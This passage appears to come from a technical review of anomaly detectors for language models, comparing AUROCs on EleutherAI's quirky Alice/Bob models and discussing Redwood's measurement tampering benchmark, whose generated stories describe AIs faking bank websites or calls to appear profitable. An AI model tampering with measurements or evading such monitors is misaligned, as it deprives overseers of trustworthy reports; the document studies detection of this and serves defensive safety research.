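Neither score uses the decoder, so neither measures reconstruction error. These are the AUROCs on Llama, combining the scores from different layers:

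| Score | All ten datasets | Arithmetic | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Number of never-seen latents | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance, latents | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |

The first four detectors are nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on everything else, so an average of about 0.74 doesn't describe their performance on any single dataset.

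### Llama models that did not become quirky

Some of the low scores occur because the model treats Alice and Bob alike, which leaves no anomalous mechanism to detect. The paper is inconsistent about which datasets this happened on with Llama. One passage lists SciQ, Hemisphere and a dataset about authors, while another lists SciQ, Hemisphere and NLI.

An earlier EleutherAI update on the same project supports the second list. For each character, EleutherAI measured how much better the model predicted that character's own answers than the other character's, and took the smaller of the two differences. A negative result means at least one character doesn't behave as intended. On Llama, the result was negative for SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere.

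Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their Llama averages match the means over all ten datasets. Without the three doubtful datasets, the averages are 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.846 for the latent count, and 0.843 for both the local outlier factor and the diagonal distance. The local outlier factor loses its lead, which came from slightly higher scores on models with nothing to detect.

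The failures on Population and Sentiment remain real, because Llama did learn to treat the characters differently on both. The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.491 on Population and 0.541 on Sentiment, and the latent count scored 0.481 and 0.454.

Mistral's results were different. This table gives the average over the detectors that used only the trusted set for fitting, and the best result among them:

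| Dataset | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
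| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The average detector scored 0.909 on Mistral but 0.494 on Llama for the Population dataset, although the questions and names were the same. Testing only Mistral would have made the dataset seem easy. EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident than Mistral outside arithmetic and that Llama's Bob answers leaned towards the truth. More training probably wouldn't have helped, since EleutherAI had already trained until the loss on held-out data began to rise.

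Access to the unlabelled test inputs helped on Sentiment. Johnston and colleagues tried a score called quantum entropy, based on directions in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones. It reached 0.789 on Llama and 0.975 on Mistral, so the activations contained a usable signal that the other detectors mostly missed. On Population, it reached only 0.538 on Llama.

### What a correlation of 0.99 means

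Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the AUROCs of two detectors, the latent count and the Mahalanobis distance. Each data point is one dataset at one layer. The detectors therefore succeed on the same datasets, but they could still flag different prompts.

Suppose two detectors both give two normal prompts scores of 1 and 3. The first detector gives anomaly P a score of 2 and anomaly Q a score of 4, and the second swaps those two scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but with a threshold of 3.5, the first flags only Q and the second flags only P.

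Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the arithmetic and non-arithmetic datasets. If we use the combined score for each dataset instead of single layers, the correlation over all ten datasets is again 0.99. Over the five non-arithmetic datasets, it falls to about 0.5, though five points are too few for a reliable estimate.

Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. If so, reconstruction error should also do well on arithmetic and badly elsewhere. That guess is reasonable, but the latent count supports it only weakly, because an SAE can use never-seen latents to reconstruct an anomaly well. Activation-based detectors also disagree at times. At Keenan and colleagues' first backdoor checkpoint, the VAE was close to chance while the Mahalanobis distance did much better.

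### Comparing with the wrong normal

The normalizing flow's poor result may be more relevant to reconstruction error. A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible mapping from complicated data to a simple distribution, here a set of independent Laplace distributions. An activation counts as unusual if its mapped version has a low probability density.

EleutherAI used flows trained on the original Llama's activations. The density score, which compares an activation with those of the original Llama, averaged 0.581. The Mahalanobis distance between the mapped activation and the trusted mean averaged 0.737, almost the same as for raw activations. Both scores used the same flow and layers, so the mapping itself had not destroyed the signal. EleutherAI infers that either the fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had shifted the activations away from those the flow was trained on.

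On subtraction, the density score reached an AUROC of 0.906 at layer 23. Its average over layers 23 and 29 was 0.507, which implies an AUROC of about 0.11 at layer 29, where the flow usually scored Bob prompts as more normal than Alice prompts.

A public SAE has the same problem if a detector uses its raw reconstruction error. The error depends on how well the activation fits what the SAE learned from the original model, and the detector uses the trusted set only to choose a threshold. Fine-tuning might raise the error on both Alice and Bob prompts. Comparing the public SAE's error with that of a PCA or small autoencoder fitted to the trusted activations could test this.

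### Which way the activations move

EleutherAI measured the separation between Alice and Bob prompts as the squared distance between their mean activations divided by the total variance. This ratio also helps predict how a reconstruction-error detector might perform. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no Mahalanobis detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

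Suppose the squared distance between the Alice and Bob means is 1% of the total variance, both groups have the same spread, and the Alice prompts are centred on the trusted mean. If a PCA detector keeps 95% of the variance, the residual on Alice prompts averages 5% of the total variance. The shift between the means raises the average residual on Bob prompts by at most 1% of the total variance, a fifth of the Alice average, and reaches that maximum only if it lies entirely in the discarded directions. If the residual consists of 100 directions with equal Gaussian variance, the AUROC in this best case is about 0.82. If only 5% of the squared shift lies in those directions, the AUROC is about 0.52.

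So the direction of the shift matters as much as its size. The closest evidence comes from EleutherAI's first update, which tested a Mahalanobis distance computed only along the top principal components. It uses the directions that a PCA residual would ignore. The results on Mistral were:

| Dataset | All directions | Top directions only |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
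| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.754 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.367 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.673 |

The average is 0.871 with all directions and 0.828 with only the top ones. On multiplication and subtraction, the top directions alone gave a perfect ranking. A PCA residual would discard those directions, although the remaining ones might also rank the prompts perfectly. The Hemisphere result is more encouraging for a PCA residual, because the lower-variance directions clearly helped. On Sentiment and NLI, leaving out the lower-variance directions improved detection, so a residual that uses only those directions would probably do poorly.

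Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the low-variance directions of an image classifier's activations accounted for all of the anomaly detection performance. Results on the quirky models don't show clearly whether the same is true there. Nobody seems to have scored the same activations with the PCA residual, which would be the obvious follow-up.

### The name experiment

On the original quirky datasets, where a detector could succeed by recognising a single name, Mallen and colleagues' probe-based detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. It did significantly worse with varied names, although EleutherAI had expected it to cope because a good probe for the answer should ignore who is speaking. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. With more names, the scores fell or did not improve on every dataset except modular addition, and many of the drops were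 large.

The varied names reduce the problem but don't remove it. All the names appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the model has to identify which group a name belongs to before it can select a rule. A detector could respond to that group label without responding to the faulty rule itself. Whether the label counts as content or as part of the mechanism is debatable.

Johnston and colleagues list modular addition on Mistral among the cases where the model failed to learn quirky behaviour, yet the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups of prompts perfectly in EleutherAI's tests. If the model really used the same procedure for both groups, the perfect score is a failure, because every flag was a false alarm. Alternatively, the model may have begun to represent the groups differently before this had much effect on its answers.

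Comparing prompts where Alice and Bob agree with prompts where they disagree doesn't settle the question either. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed, so the detector didn't depend on Bob giving a wrong answer. We would expect this from a detector that recognises Bob's procedure, but also from one that recognises his name.

As with the backdoors, a better control would be to run the detector on the model before fine-tuning, when any separation would have to come from the names. Reconstruction error would need the same control.

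Results for Mistral on NLI suggest that some anomalies may be easier to find in how a model uses its activations than in the activations themselves. EleutherAI used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head affected the choice between "Yes" and "No". The local outlier factor scored 0.925 on these estimates but only 0.513 on the activations. Reconstruction error on the activations might well miss this anomaly too. EleutherAI also suggested that the model may compute both characters' answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end, in which case the activations before the choice could look much the same for both characters.

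EleutherAI also tested adversarial images, where names and topics play no part. The Mahalanobis distance reached about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks.

### When the correct answers change

In SciQ, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions could therefore treat the answer "false" as an anomaly.

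Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 3 for "true" and −3 for "false", and the second is 0 for Alice and 2 for Bob. Every trusted activation is (3, 0), so the detector always reconstructs (3, 0).

| Test prompt | Activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Alice correctly answers "false" | (−3, 0) | 36 |
| Bob correctly answers "false" | (−3, 2) | 40 |
| Bob wrongly answers "true" | (3, 2) | 4 |

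The detector rates Bob's wrong answer as much more normal than Alice's correct one. If the trusted set had contained both answers, one principal direction would have been enough to reconstruct them, and the errors would have been 0 for Alice and 4 for Bob.

EleutherAI's results fit this explanation. On SciQ, the Mahalanobis distance along the top directions scored 0.496 when Alice and Bob agreed but 0.195 when they disagreed. When they disagree, Bob nearly always answers "true", like the trusted examples.

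In Population, the answers shifted just as sharply between the easy and hard Alice questions, yet the full Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 on Mistral. At layer 16, the first principal component of the plotted activations separated the normal prompts from the anomalous ones. The second separated the trusted prompts from the normal test prompts, and EleutherAI thinks it may track the size of the city's population. A change in the answers therefore doesn't always make a detector fail, but it makes the result hard to interpret. Balancing the answers in the trusted set before fitting the detector would avoid this problem.

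### The measurement tampering benchmark

Quirky models follow faulty rules, but their datasets include no attempts to make an outcome look better than it is. The benchmark by Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, includes such tampering. A language model predicts several measurements, and the task is to distinguish real positives, where the measurements are good because the outcome is good, from fake positives, where tampering has made them look good.

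The benchmark has four datasets:

- **Diamond in a vault** is the set of Python programs with a protector and a robber. Their actions come from 29 easy templates, the only ones used in the trusted set, and 76 hard ones.
- **Generated stories** are about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. Some of the AIs plan to fake the bank's website or phone calls instead. GPT-4 predicts what an auditor would find and whether the money is really there.
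- **Text properties** asks whether a text meets a condition that would trigger three edits. Edits triggered by other conditions can make it look as if the condition was met.
- **Function correctness** asks whether a program is right, using test cases as the measurements. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

The vault's training data contains 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives. The task is offline because a detector may use the untrusted programs and their measurements, though not the labels that identify the fakes.

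Most of the techniques that Roger and colleagues tried train a probe on the activation that the model uses to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. The most successful one is designed to detect tampering. When some measurements of the diamond are positive and others aren't, an attempt to tamper with them has probably failed. The probe learns to separate these inconsistent cases from the trusted set, in the hope that it will also recognise successful tampering.

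Another technique, the dirtiness probe, is closer to anomaly detection. It learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, both real and fake, assuming that the fake ones look less like the trusted set than the real ones do. Roger and colleagues also tried removing the direction that represents "all measurements positive" before training a probe. In another method, they fine-tuned the model but left out the untrusted positives when training its overall prediction.

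The evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on the vault programs, compared with 0.91 for the dirtiness probe and 0.89 for the fine-tuning method. The evidence probe also did best on the stories, but it was far from perfect, and probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5. The evidence and dirtiness probes beat the simple baselines on text properties, but none of the new techniques beat them on function correctness.

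The paper contradicts itself about the vault results. One passage says no technique came close to a probe trained on the true labels, while others say several nearly matched it. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the research group's summary of the work, is less optimistic about most of the datasets.

The model predicted the measurements least accurately on the two datasets with the worst results. Its AUROC for predicting whether all measurements would be positive was 0.75 on text properties and 0.80 on function correctness, compared with more than 0.9 on the other two datasets. A model that can't predict the measurements may not represent the tampering at all, in which case no detector could find it in the activations.

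A later Redwood post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, treats the task as one case of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, and argues that it is more likely to be solvable than the general problem. Redwood then seems to have stopped this line of research. In *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, Daniels-Koch asked why and guessed that other safety work looked more promising. EleutherAI also made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority after its results on Llama.

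### The missing test

Roger and colleagues' comparison does not include a reconstruction-error detector or the Mahalanobis distance. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published result for reconstruction error on these datasets. The vault dataset would be a good first test, because in principle tampering should break a pattern that holds throughout the trusted set.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is gone, and another is 1 if the model expects all the checks to be positive and 0 if not. Trusted programs can only give (1, 1) or (0, 0), so PCA with one direction reconstructs them perfectly. A fake positive gives (0, 1). PCA reconstructs it as (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5. If the detector is fitted only to trusted positives, it reconstructs every input as (1, 1), and the fake positive's error rises to 1.

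An SAE trained on broad data might have one latent for the diamond and another for the checks. It would then reconstruct the fake positive well. The test should therefore include a detector fitted to the trusted programs alongside any public SAE.

A researcher would first train the model to predict the measurements on both trusted and untrusted programs, as Roger and colleagues did. The researcher would then record the activation at the last token of each trusted positive and fit the PCA or autoencoder to these activations. The balanced trusted set provides about 2,500 of them, and the researcher should hold some out to check the error on normal programs. The benchmark aligns the ends of the programs, so differences in token position wouldn't affect the error.

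The detector would then score new untrusted programs whose checks all came out positive, and the aim is for the fakes to have higher errors. The Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor should use the same activations. The dirtiness probe would show how much access to the untrusted programs helps, and a probe trained on the true labels would indicate how much information a linear detector could find.

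Unfamiliar code could still explain a good result, because fake positives contain tampering code, which never appears in the trusted set. Roger and colleagues removed from the test set any program where the diamond was present but at least one check would have been positive without it. These programs make up about half of the generated data and would be a useful control group. If their errors were as high as those of the fake positives, the detector would be responding to the tampering code and not to the missing diamond. Such a detector could still help discourage tampering, but the result would not show that it detects whether the diamond is there.

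The stories would be a harder test. The trusted stories are in very simple English, while the untrusted ones vary in style, so reconstruction error might be high for almost every untrusted story. Some of the honest AIs also earn money by hacking or forgery, which makes their plans sound like tampering. In other stories, outsiders try to make a successful AI look like it failed. With only about 420 trusted stories, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance would be undefined without correction. A PCA residual would avoid that problem, but it might still be high because of an unfamiliar writing style rather than a forged bank balance.
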